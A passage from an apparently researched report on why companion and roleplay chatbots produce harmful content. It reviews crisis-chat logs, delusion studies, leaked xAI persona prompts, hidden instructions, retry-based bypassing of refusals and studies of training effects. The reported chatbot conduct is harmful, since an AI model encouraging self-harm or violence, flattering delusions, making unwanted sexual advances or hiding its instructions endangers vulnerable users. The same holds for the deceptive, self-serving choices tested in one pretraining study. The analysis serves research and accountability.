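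These accounts are the most direct descriptions here of chatbots initiating harmful content, and they cover several 2025 products rather than one app's early models. But they rely on participants' memories, which the researchers chose to treat as authoritative without checking them against logs. A participant may have forgotten giving a cue, or never known that a remark would act as one. Some developers gave this explanation to users who complained. "Most pervasive" is the researchers' judgement of what the interviews had in common, and they don't report how many of the 20 participants had the experience.

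Deng and colleagues heard both kinds of story when they interviewed 16 adults in Australia. One man said he repeatedly started sexual conversations with a character and had to be careful because "the system can give you anything". Another participant said that characters sometimes became "too sexual or suggestive when I was not looking for that". The chatbot complied in the first account but initiated in the second. A third participant had gone to a harsh character to vent and found that its increasingly toxic replies fuelled their anger. That exchange began with the user's choice of character and then escalated, which is closest to step 3.

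### How chatbots answered people in crisis

Chat logs largely avoid the problems of cropping and memory. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of these people came through a support group, and some had already told their stories to journalists. The researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusion, such as a belief that the chatbot was sentient or that the user had invented faster-than-light travel. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o, so these are largely conversations with a general assistant.

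The team drew up 28 codes for things that users and chatbots might write. A Gemini model applied them to every message, with the three previous messages as context. On a test set of 560 messages, its agreement with the majority of human raters was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57. Two researchers then checked every user message that the model had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 marked as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 marked as violent.

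The researchers looked at what the chatbot wrote soon after each confirmed message. It acknowledged the user's feelings after 66.2 per cent of suicidal messages and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4 per cent, but it encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9 per cent, or in about seven cases. It did much worse after violent messages, discouraging violence in 16.7 per cent of cases and encouraging it in 33.3 per cent. One passage of the paper gives 17 per cent for encouragement, but this looks like a mistake, since the paper's chart and Moore and colleagues' online summary both give a third.

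In one exchange, a user told a chatbot that he wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he thought the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and, if he still wanted revenge, carry it out with her beside him.

All these percentages describe how chatbots responded to something the user had written. They measure compliance and some escalation, but they don't measure how often a chatbot raised suicide or violence first. The numbers are also small and come from people whose conversations had already gone badly wrong.

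With romance, it is harder to tell whether the chatbot is initiating or complying. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. The first figure fits a chatbot that follows the user's lead. Users may not have asked for the claims of sentience, although many of them had said elsewhere that they thought the chatbot was conscious.

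Moore and colleagues also tested which topics went with longer conversations by predicting how many more messages would follow each message, allowing for its position in the conversation. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. They also went on longer when the chatbot claimed sentience, exaggerated its abilities or told the user that their ideas had great significance. A declaration of love might keep a person talking, or a person who is already attached might both talk for longer and invite such declarations. The analysis can't separate these explanations.

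The logs are also not quite as complete as they appear. ChatGPT exports a conversation as a tree, with a new branch wherever the user regenerated a reply or edited a message, and the researchers kept only one branch of each tree. One person interviewed by Eom and colleagues described pressing "retry" after a refusal until the request went through on the fifth attempt. A log that kept only the last branch would leave out the refusals. The researchers also left out messages marked as hidden from the user, such as system messages, which can influence the visible reply.

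Two people wrote or received nearly half of all the messages, so the totals lean heavily on their conversations.

### Who kept the delusions going

A related study of the same 19 people comes closest to measuring who leads and who follows. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, labelled each of 390,447 messages according to whether it endorsed a delusion. About 15 per cent of the users' messages did, and 29 per cent of the chatbots'. The researchers then built a statistical model to predict each label from the ones before it. For a message by the chatbot, it has this form:

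log-odds of a delusional message = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the baseline, z₁ adds up the user's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ adds up the chatbot's own. Each message counts for less as the conversation moves on. β₁ and β₂ measure how strongly each sum influences the prediction. A similar equation predicts the user's messages.

The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but brief, with a coefficient of 5.68 that faded by about 78 per cent with each further chatbot turn. The chatbot's influence on itself was weaker, with a coefficient of 1.25, but it faded by only about 24 per cent a turn, so it could build up. Averaged over the conversations, the chatbot's own earlier messages added 1.09 to the log-odds of another delusional message, roughly tripling the odds, while the user's messages added 0.24, raising the odds by about a quarter.

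In these logs, a sudden rise in delusional content from the chatbot tended to follow similar content from the user, but the chatbot's own earlier messages did more than the user's to keep it going. The chatbot also influenced the user. When the researchers removed this influence from their statistical model, the model fitted the data much worse.

The result makes it unlikely that, for these 19 people, the chatbot alone drove the delusions or merely echoed the user. It doesn't identify who wrote the first delusional message in each conversation. Granger causality, the method used, tests whether one speaker's past messages help predict the other's next one, and something outside the chat could be driving both. An experiment could settle the matter, but it would be unethical because it would mean provoking delusions in real people.

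These findings are also hard to apply to roleplay because the labels excluded fictional, joking and hypothetical statements, so a character's lines in an openly invented scene should not count. In practice, the boundary between fiction and reality was unstable. Moore and colleagues describe one person who had the chatbot play a recurring character from a screenplay and fell in love with it. Another moved from discussing science fiction to believing they were a character with supernatural powers. We do not know whether threats or sexual content in ordinary roleplay follow the same pattern of quick influence from the user and slow influence from the chatbot.

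### Everything 102 people typed

Deng and colleagues recorded every message between their participants and AI characters, rather than collecting cases of harm. They recruited 102 adults in Australia who had used AI companions before, and excluded anyone with a serious mental health condition. Participants chatted on a website for seven days, then stopped for seven days. This produced 17,305 pairs of a participant's message and the character's reply, or about 24 pairs per person per day of chatting.

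The website was a research copy of Character.AI. The team took the names and descriptions of 500 popular characters, had GPT-5 write backstories and typical scenes for them, and used GPT-4.1 to generate the replies. The site did not use Character.AI's own models, filters or prompts. Of the participants, 91.2 per cent said the characters were at least as good as they had expected. This suggests the experience was realistic, but it does not show whether the two products fail equally often.

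OpenAI's moderation software screened all the pairs, and two researchers checked the ones it flagged. Adding up the four groups into which the study divided its participants gives these totals:

| Category | Flagged pairs | Share of all 17,305 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 1,658 | 9.6% |
| Harassment | 1,153 | 6.7% |
| Self-harm | 70 | 0.4% |
| Sex | 23 | 0.1% |
| Hate | 8 | under 0.1% |

A flag applies to the whole pair, so it doesn't show whether the participant or the character raised the subject. In the researchers' example of violence, the participant described cutting up an opponent and the character cheered. In their example of self-harm, the participant asked Walter White, the drug maker from *Breaking Bad*, whether he would rather die or go to prison, and he chose death. The participant had raised the subject, and the reply suited the character. A flag also doesn't show that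 the chatbot complied. In the sexual example, the participant made a crude request and the character turned it down. The 70 self-harm pairs are therefore exchanges that touched on self-harm, and a character could have brought it up in only some unknown fraction of them.

Deng and colleagues sorted participants by their scores for depression, loneliness and social anxiety. The healthiest group, with 57 people, had the highest share of flagged pairs, about 24 per cent, compared with between 6 and 12 per cent in the others. Nearly all of its flags were for violence or harassment. Many people in this group probably enjoyed staging fights, since it would be odd for chatbots to attack the healthiest participants most. The researchers also suggest that this group was deliberately testing boundaries. Self-harm was a partial exception, as the group with high scores on all three measures had a slightly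 higher rate of flagged pairs (26 out of 4,012) than the healthiest group (36 out of 9,211).

On average, the first flag of the day came between 13 and 46 per cent of the way through a person's chat. The researchers took this to mean that risky content emerges after some build-up, but chance alone could produce much the same result. If flags fell at random, the first would come on average halfway through a chat with one flag, a third of the way through a chat with two, and a sixth of the way through a chat with five. The rates of violence and harassment fell over the week, so the study shows no sign of characters growing steadily more aggressive from day to day. But participants had to chat for only about ten minutes a day, so the results reveal little about sessions that last for hours.

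### Why these records give no rate for all users

Reviews and posts can't show how often chatbots produce unprompted harmful content, because they don't include the total number of replies. Replika had more than ten million registered users by October 2024, but nobody outside the company knows the total number of messages from which the 800 complaints arose. The number of harmful replies is also uncertain, because one review might describe a single bad line or a year of them, and a user who deletes the app in disgust may never write a review.

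Selective posting can greatly distort a percentage. If Replika users were ten times as likely to post a harmful exchange as a harmless one, the 29 per cent that Zhang and colleagues found among posted excerpts would correspond to about 4 per cent of all exchanges. If they were a thousand times as likely, it would correspond to 0.04 per cent. We can't tell from the screenshots which figure is closer.

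Public posts can also understate how often a problem occurs. In the Reddit communities that *Me and My Bot* covers, sex was the main subject of fewer than 8 per cent of posts about relationships with chatbots. But some of those forums ban explicit material, and people may prefer not to discuss their sexual roleplay with strangers. They may also keep embarrassing complaints to themselves for the same reason.

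Donated logs contain much more of a conversation than a screenshot does, though often not everything the user wrote or read. The donors also came forward because they had been through something terrible. Without similar logs from people who came to no harm, the donated logs can't show which features of the conversations were dangerous. Constant praise, for example, might be just as common in chats that end well. The interviews with long-term users are unlikely to include people who had left after a bad experience, because Eom and colleagues recruited from communities where those people were unlikely to be.

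Deng and colleagues recorded everything, so they can calculate how often something happened, but their sample is too small for rare events. If a truly unprompted threat occurred once in a million replies, a study of this size would have less than a 2 per cent chance of recording even one.

A company's logs could fill most of these gaps. Researchers could draw a random sample of conversations, search it for harmful replies, trace each one back to the first harmful line and place that line on the five-step scale. They could read the system prompt and the character definition, which would help them tell step 4 from step 1. They could also see which replies the user had discarded or rewritten, and whether harmful replies became more common after a particular update. They could then compare each conversation that turned harmful with others that had the same character and a similar history but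 didn't.

Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers. That would help, but records of harm alone would again not show how often harm occurs across all chats. A random sample of ordinary chats is just as important.

Finding the cases would still take careful reading. Suppose one reply in 100,000 contains an unprompted threat, and a classifier catches all of them but also wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. It would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. False alarms seem to be a problem in practice too. When people checked the messages that software had marked as violent in the donated logs, they rejected more than a third. Even a perfect count wouldn't always identify the cause. If a company changed its model and its system prompt in the same update and threats doubled, the logs would show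 the increase but not which change caused it.

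## Could hidden instructions explain outputs that look unprompted?

A harmful reply that looks unprompted may be a response to something else in the context, which is worth checking before blaming the model's training. A stranger may have written the character to behave that way, or the company may have put the instruction in its system prompt. Stored memories can bring back an old subject, and some apps send messages that the user never asked for. The visible chat may also differ from what the model wrote, because users can discard or rewrite replies.

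### Characters written by strangers

The news site Futurism found dozens of Character.AI characters built around self-harm, with hundreds of thousands of chats between them. One had a profile with the phrase "struggles with self-harm", and it described injuring itself when Futurism opened a chat from an account with a stated age of 14. Harrison Dupré found dozens of characters on the platform that invited users to discuss and roleplay suicidal thoughts.

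Anyone who read those profiles knew the theme, but to a user who hadn't, the chatbot would seem to bring up self-harm by itself, sometimes at the very start of the chat. Kieserman and colleagues explain that a chat on Character.AI usually begins with a greeting of up to 4,096 characters that the chatbot's creator typed, although creators can also have the model generate a variation on it for each new chat. A screenshot of a chatbot's first message may therefore show a person's writing rather than the model's.

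Other characters' profiles give less warning. The public description holds only 500 characters, so it can present a shy classmate while the private definition describes his jealousy for pages. Kieserman and colleagues found controlling or obsessive attachment in 18 per cent of the most popular characters and 9 per cent of a random sample. The popular characters had a median of nearly 29 million interactions, against 796 in the random sample, so users spend far more of their time with them. Character.AI's basic filter for new characters checks for keywords such as slurs and profanity, which a creator doesn't need to describe a cruel man.

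A line in a definition can have no visible effect for most of a session. Suppose the definition of Tomas, the innkeeper in the earlier example, includes the sentence "Tomas never forgives a guest for leaving." For forty turns the user asks about the soup, the snow and a clock in the hall. Then the user writes, "I'll just check on the car." The software includes the definition in the context for every reply, and the sentence about leaving now applies to the scene. Tomas bolts the door and promises that the user will regret taking another step.

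To use invented figures, the probability of a threat might be one in a million while the conversation is about soup, even with that sentence in the definition. The remark about the car might raise it to one in 100,000 without the sentence and one in five with it. The user sees only a threat in response to a remark about a car, and a tester who tried the definition only in conversations about soup would think it harmless.

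Kieserman and colleagues leave open whether violent descriptions always produce violent chatbots, and whether chatbots can turn violent without them. Their own tests included an unprompted turn toward flirtation. A researcher asked a character how old it was, and the exchange quickly took on intimate undertones. The team had made the character for an experiment about ages, so a stranger's definition wasn't responsible. Character.AI's own instructions or the model's training could have caused it.

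### The prompts behind xAI's companions

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Ani, an animated girlfriend character in its Grok app. According to Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion*, an X user posted what they claimed were Ani's instructions on the day Musk announced the character. A copy that circulated online, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, describes Ani as the user's codependent girlfriend, who is "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and shouts expletives when jealous. Other instructions are to be sexually explicit, to "initiate most of the time", and to avoid asking whether users are comfortable with a topic, because this "feels unnatural". Several headings include a note not to mention what follows unless the user asks.

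The copy of the prompt does not come from xAI, but it is probably close to the real one. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* quoted matching phrases in the week of the launch and attributed them to xAI. In August, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for several personas, including Ani. OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the prompts' contents to "intentional design choices".

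In *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, Conger interviewed a Grok user named Carlos who regretted his sexual conversations with Ani. He told the chatbot he was married and wanted no more intimacy. It swore at him and expressed jealousy, and when he pointed out that it was an AI companion, it responded as if he had insulted it.

On screen, a man politely sets a boundary and the character abuses him for it. The leaked prompt makes it look as if the model was following instructions, which would put the exchange at step 4 of the scale. But a jealous girlfriend hearing about a wife is a stock scene, and a model might write it from a much milder prompt. Users told Conger that Ani turned to sexual topics sooner than Valentine, the male companion in the same app. This suggests that the characters' instructions made a difference, though people may also have approached the two characters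 differently.

A prompt can produce behavior that looks like a result of training. The exposed instructions for a conspiracy theorist persona include the phrase "Keep the human engaged", followed by advice to ask follow-up questions. Someone who saw only the chat might conclude that xAI had trained the model to prolong conversations, but a single sentence in the prompt could have had the same effect.

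There is also a confirmed case of a hidden instruction producing content unrelated to the conversation. In May 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in replies to unrelated posts on X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* covers the episode, which xAI attributed to an unauthorised change to the system prompt. This was not roleplay, but it shows how strange a chatbot can seem to people who can't read its instructions.

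A hidden instruction can cause harmful output even if it looks harmless. In July 2025 xAI investigated why Grok was repeating unsavoury material on X. In a statement quoted in the forum thread *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion on controversial questions*, it blamed an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user, which had made Grok stick to earlier posts in the X thread, even offensive ones. A search of the prompt for hateful or violent words would have missed that line. In a roleplay, a similar instruction could make a chatbot keep the story dark after a single dark turn.

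Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that in long conversations Good Rudi, a red panda that Grok offers to teenagers, began to reply in the voices of the adult companions and with their explicit content. This is harder to explain by Good Rudi's persona, since nobody would knowingly write such content into a character for teenagers. The change of voice may mean that a software fault mixed up the companions' settings, in which case the model may have been following instructions meant for another character. If the fault was in the model, the length of the conversation is the more obvious explanation.

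### Old memories and unasked messages

An app with a memory can save facts about the user, or search old chats for messages that resemble the current one and copy them into the context. Either method can separate a remark from the story it belonged to. Suppose a user plays a hostage drama in March and the app saves the note "enjoys being threatened". In June the user starts a story about a bakery, the app inserts the note, and the baker threatens the user's character with a knife. The threat looks like step 1 because the current chat contains no cue, but the user supplied one three months earlier.

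Memory could also explain why an unwanted subject keeps returning, such as the Nomi companion's sexual fetish described in the interviews by Eom and colleagues. Every attempt to discuss the problem would have put the subject back into the context. That might explain why the fetish kept coming up but, if the participant's account is right, not why it first appeared. Deleting the history may solve the problem, but it also removes the evidence. Carlos deleted his chats with Ani in August, which effectively erased the chatbot's memory and left him without a transcript to compare with the prompt.

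Some apps also send messages first. Common Sense Media found that Grok's companions used push notifications to invite users to continue conversations, including sexual scenarios. A language model produces text only when software runs it, so someone at the company decided to send these messages and probably wrote an instruction for them. The subject may still come from the user's earlier chats, as it did in the messages Nomi sent to Al Nowatzki. Checking for a hidden instruction requires seeing everything the software gave the model when it requested the message.

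### Replies that users discard or rewrite

Most roleplay apps let users regenerate a reply they don't like. If each reply to a message has probability p of being explicit, the chance of getting at least one explicit reply in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5 per cent, ten attempts give a 40 per cent chance. A user who wants explicit content can keep that one reply, which can then set a precedent for later ones. The person who told Eom and colleagues about pressing "retry" until the chatbot stopped refusing said it then resisted less and less.

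Regenerating replies can just as easily hide harmful content that the chatbot introduced unprompted. A user who hates violence might discard three threatening replies and keep the fourth, leaving no threats in the transcript.

Editing goes further, because the user writes the chatbot's line. Jerry Ruoti, Character.AI's head of trust and safety, claimed in CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death* that Sewell Setzer had rewritten some replies, and that Setzer, not the character, had written the most sexually graphic ones.

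The claim includes no number and doesn't establish who introduced the romance or who wrote the milder sexual replies. It also doesn't cover the last exchange, in which the character asked him to come home. Character.AI could make the claim because it had access to a record of the edits, and an outsider would need the same record to check it.

The timing of the edits also matters. *Character AI feature on mobile phone*, a reposted news report, notes that the chatbot factored a user's edits into its later replies. One rewritten line could therefore lead the model to generate many explicit replies. But if the model's replies had turned sexual before the first edit, the edits only took them further. OODA Loop's *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens* reports that Character.AI later stopped minors from editing replies.

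### "You must have said it somewhere"

Several of the people Eom and colleagues interviewed had complained to a company about unwanted content. The participant with the Nomi companion described a lead developer who answered such complaints on a forum with "you must have said it somewhere", or asked whether the user was sure they hadn't wanted it. By this account, the developer also deleted negative posts and blocked people asking in good faith. Another participant got a "wall of legalese" from a Replika moderator, who suggested the participant had probably tried to jailbreak the chatbot (trick it into breaking its rules). A third left Nomi because its developers became confrontational with people who reported problems.

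The users said the content had appeared spontaneously while they were working through their feelings, writing or just talking. We have the developers' position only from users who were angry with them.

The developers' explanation is plausible, since a user can give a cue without noticing, as with the remark about the car. But that would usually make the case step 2, a cue without a request, and the user would still have good reason to complain. A developer with access to the logs could also quote the remark, or any jailbreaking attempts, from the user's messages. Without such a quotation, the claim that the user must have prompted or jailbroken the chatbot is a guess that favours the company.

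Users are also guessing when they report that an output was unprompted, because they can't see the system prompt or, often, the memories and the character definition. Some may be too embarrassed to mention what they had written earlier.

On platforms with user-made characters, people can also blame the creator. Kieserman and colleagues found that some Reddit users blamed bad behaviour on creators who didn't understand the platform, while others suspected that the person complaining had provoked it. Some creators put disclaimers in their characters' greetings to signal that they did not fully control what the character might write. The disclaimers were reasonable, because creators could see their own definition but not the company's instructions.

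### The evidence that would settle a case

To test for a hidden instruction, an investigator needs everything the model read before the first harmful line.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt in use that day | The company | Whether the company called for the behaviour |
| Character definition as it then stood | The creator and the company | Whether a stranger wrote the content or a cue for it |
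| Saved memories and retrieved messages | The company; users can read some of them on some products | Whether an older chat supplied the subject |
| Discarded and edited replies | The company, if it keeps them | Whether the user selected or wrote the line |
| Model version and sampling settings | The company | Whether the reply was likely or a rare draw |

Asking the chatbot for its instructions is not a reliable way to learn them. It may have been told not to mention them, and it can make things up, as the test characters with conflicting ages did.

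The sampling settings matter because they change how often unlikely words appear. A model gives each possible token i a score zᵢ, and the software usually turns the scores into probabilities like this:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which the company or sometimes the user can set. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. With only two candidates, a probability of 1 per cent at T = 1 rises to about 4.5 per cent at T = 1.5. An app that raises the temperature to make its characters livelier will also get more of the replies that the model gives a low probability.

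With all this material, the company could rebuild the context and generate the reply again, say 1,000 times. If 200 of the replies contain a threat, something in the context made threats likely, and the company could then look for it by removing one part at a time. If none do, the true rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, and the original threat was either a rare output or the result of something missing from the reconstruction. This only works if the company has kept the old model and prompts.

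### Cases that hidden text does not explain

The student's homework session with Gemini is the clearest exception. He was not talking to a character, so there was no character definition in which a stranger could have hidden instructions. Google's system prompt was presumably in the context, but the company had no reason to ask for abuse. A harmless instruction could conceivably have led to abuse by accident, as xAI's did on X, but Grok had hostile posts to copy, and the visible homework session contained no hostile text.

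Nowatzki created his own companions on Nomi, so a character definition written by a stranger cannot explain what they said. Nor can it explain most of the advances that Replika users reported, because each user shapes their own companion. The companies' prompts could still have contributed, as could Google's in the Gavalas case. Where the user had already raised suicide or self-harm, that explains why the subject came up, though a hidden instruction might explain why the chatbot responded so badly.

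Character definitions are most promising as an explanation for the Character.AI cases in which the chatbot allegedly initiated the harmful content, such as the sexual messages to Juliana Peralta and the insults in Kentucky's complaint. Even there, a suggestive definition might explain only part of the output. If a creator describes a character as "possessive", the model still has to come up with a specific threat, such as one involving a bolted door.

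## Does the training text supply the harmful turns?

A model learns how possessive characters behave from its training text. For most language models, this text includes novels, amateur fiction and forum arguments. Models in some companion apps also train on logs of earlier roleplays. One hypothesis is that these texts turn to conflict so often that a darker line can be a likely continuation even when the user doesn't want one. The text game AI Dungeon is an early example, and researchers have since tested parts of the hypothesis by changing the training text.

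### From next-word prediction to a threat

During pretraining, the model assigns probabilities to the next token of a real document. The software checks which token actually came next and adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

Over a large body of text, training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. If three in a hundred stories with a given opening go straight on to a threat, a well-trained model gives a threat a probability of about 3 per cent after that opening. The user's wishes affect these probabilities only if something in the context indicates them.

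Threats are common in fiction because writers need something to happen, and few people would publish a story in which nothing goes wrong. Forums probably have a similar slant, since people are more likely to start a thread about a quarrel than about a pleasant dinner.

A chat may also leave it unclear what kind of story it belongs to. The probability of a threat is then an average over the possibilities:

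P(threat | chat) = Σₖ P(k | chat) × P(threat | k, chat)

Here k stands for a kind of text, such as a cosy romance or a thriller. The model needn't contain a list of genres, but it should predict roughly as if it did. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chat at the snowed-in inn has a 95 per cent chance of being a cosy story and a 5 per cent chance of being a thriller. The chance that the next line contains a threat is one in a million in the cosy story and one in a hundred in the thriller. The overall chance of a threat is then about one in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from the thriller, even though the thriller is less likely. Over 200 replies at that rate, the chance of at least one threat is about 10 per cent.

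If the model happens to sample one threat from Tomas, the chance that the story is a thriller rises to 99.8 per cent on the same figures. More menace then becomes likely, and the story can change genre.

This fits steps 2 and 3 of the scale well, because a small cue, such as a remark about leaving, can make the darker genre more likely. It fits the student's homework session with Gemini less well, because that session wasn't a story. Still, the web contains plenty of contempt for old and dependent people that a model could reproduce.

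### AI Dungeon and its 93 stories

Latitude, a Utah startup, launched AI Dungeon in December 2019. Players typed what their character did or said, and a language model wrote what happened next. Simonite (2021), in *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*, called the game a new form of collaboration between people and machines. Six weeks after launch it had more than a million players, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. The game first ran on OpenAI's GPT-2, and in 2020 Latitude got early access to its more powerful successor, GPT-3.

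Latitude fine-tuned these models (trained them further on a smaller set of texts) using 93 interactive stories it picked from the web, in which readers choose what to do next. Such stories usually address the reader as "you", so a villain who threatens the hero is threatening the player.

In April 2021, OpenAI found that some players were using AI Dungeon to generate sexual stories involving children. The copy of Simonite's report in the AI Incident Database attributes these stories to words the players had typed, so the model was complying with their prompts. OpenAI demanded immediate action, and Latitude, the game's developer, rushed out a filter that blocked many innocent stories. Latitude also banned some players automatically and had people read private adventures. The game's rating on Google Play fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6.

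Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) reports that sexual content in AI Dungeon came from both users and the AI. In *OpenAI and Filters*, the game's developer, Latitude, later admitted that many players weren't at fault and that it had banned some of them for content they hadn't written.

*AuroraPurgatio*, by a pseudonymous critic of Latitude called Aurora, examined the 93 stories in May 2021. Latitude had removed the file of stories from its public code repository in December 2019, but a copy remained in the repository's history. Aurora searched it for key terms and found many references to violence and sexual assault, including the kind of content Latitude was then banning players for.

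Latitude's chief executive confirmed on Twitter in 2019 that the game's model had trained on this file, but that was before the company had GPT-3. The evidence for the later models comes from the stories' unusual names, such as Count Grey, Doctor Kovas and the svelk, which turned up in play so often that players joked about them. When Aurora typed the names into the game, the model tended to put the characters in the same situations as in the stories.

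A model is unlikely to invent "svelk", so the names are good evidence that material from training stories can reappear in strangers' games. They don't prove that these 93 stories caused the sexual and violent turns, because similar scenes are common elsewhere on the web.

Latitude then removed the unsafe content from the stories and trained a new model, but the game still generated unsafe content. The company attributed this to unsafe data in OpenAI's base model, which Latitude had fine-tuned. Latitude had an interest in sharing the blame. It also gave no figures from before and after the change, so the cleaning may have helped somewhat. If Latitude's account is right, though, cleaning a small set of stories isn't enough when the base model has already learned similar scenes.

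### Training chatbots to play roles

Post-training gives modern chatbots safeguards that base models lack. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how fine-tuning on roleplay data affects those safeguards. They fine-tuned 95 versions of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, each to play a different character from the RoleBench dataset. The average refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, fell from 98.46 to 74.78 per cent. The models' roleplay score, which measures how closely their replies match reference answers, rose from 19.62 to 27.32.

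The researchers then repeated the test with ten of the characters on three chatbots, using three sets of harmful requests. The table gives average refusal rates.

| Chatbot | Before roleplay training | After ordinary roleplay training | After training with the researchers' correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

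The correction gives each training example two scores:

s_role = log [P_role(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)]

s_unsafe = log [P_unsafe(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)]

Here x is the user's message and y is the character's reply. P_ref is the probability that the original chatbot gives that reply without a system prompt. P_role is the same probability with a system prompt describing the character, and P_unsafe is the probability with unsafe instructions added as well. If s_unsafe was higher than s_role, the researchers treated the example as risky and, during training, penalised the model for moving away from its original probabilities on that example.

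They also tried the penalty on the same number of randomly chosen examples. For LLaMA, this raised the refusal rate from 73.0 to 82.9 per cent, about 70 per cent of the improvement from choosing risky ones. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from fine-tuning generally pulling the model away from its earlier behaviour, and less from particularly nasty lines.

Fine-tuning on ordinary text can also do damage. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that training a Mistral model on Dolly, a general collection of instructions and answers, raised both the average toxicity and its variability among replies that weren't refusals. The average stayed fairly low, around 0.3, but some replies were highly toxic. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites evidence that a small subset of harmless-looking examples causes most of the damage. That is hard to reconcile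 with how well random examples worked for Zhao and colleagues, so it is still unclear how much removing the right examples would help.

Refusal rates after training depended heavily on the character. The version playing Freddy Krueger, the killer from a series of horror films, refused only 23.5 per cent of harmful requests. Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7 per cent, Stephen Hawking 88.9 per cent and Queen Catherine 94.0 per cent. All four versions went through the same kind of training, so fine-tuning in general can't explain the gap. Krueger's lines may have taught the model to comply with harmful requests, or they may have drawn on what it had already learned about killers in pretraining. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on a malicious character can produce traits that persist when the prompt is harmless.

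Friendly training text can also be risky. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites research in which training on warm replies raised sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by eleven percentage points. The developer of a companion app could therefore train a model on text with no villains and still make it more likely to go along with a user's harmful ideas.

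These experiments mainly measure compliance. Zhao and colleagues test whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a model that threatened people unprompted during an ordinary chat could still get a perfect score. The same training might make models more likely both to comply with harmful requests and to produce harmful content unprompted, but refusal rates only measure the first. The models were also small, with no more than 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger ones may be less affected.

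### Changing the text in pretraining

Fine-tuning changes only the last and smallest part of a model's training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to test whether training on text about dangerous AI makes a model behave that way.

They trained four models. The first got ordinary web text. For the second, they removed documents about AI or about menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which made up 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data. The third got the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents, including science fiction passages and film plots, in which AI systems behaved badly. The fourth got the same mix, except that the AI systems in the synthetic documents behaved well.

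The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered an AI assistant two actions, one of which was harmful or deceptive but useful to the AI. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions but not those in the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

| Training text | Situations covered by synthetic documents | Other situations |
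|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training. When told in a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first model still chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time in the covered situations, compared with 9 per cent for the model given good examples. But the model given extra stories of bad AI now did better than the one given ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

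This is strong evidence that the text a model trains on affects its later behaviour, and that post-training doesn't erase the effect. It doesn't support the idea that more dark text always produces a darker chatbot. Adding good examples worked much better than removing text. If that holds for roleplay, adding stories in which a lover takes rejection calmly might improve a companion app more than deleting stories about jealous lovers.

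We don't know whether this finding holds for long roleplay. The researchers changed only the training text about AI, and they tested the models with multiple-choice questions, which are very different from the fortieth turn of a romance. A closer test would vary the amount of thriller and romance text in the training data and count how often the models introduce threats or sexual content into neutral scenes.

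### Why models differ

The hypothesis explains where the harmful material comes from, but not how often it appears. Most large language models have trained on text full of murder and jealousy, yet most sessions stay harmless, and some models produce harmful content more readily than others. The calculation for the inn could give one threat in ten chats or one in ten million, depending on the figures invented for it.

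One reply is that post-training suppresses harmful continuations, but does so unevenly. Zhao and colleagues give a standard formula for what training with a reward ideally does to a model:

P_after(y | x) = P_before(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The reward r is higher for replies the developer prefers. A larger β keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the old probability of each reply by a factor that is never zero if the reward is finite.

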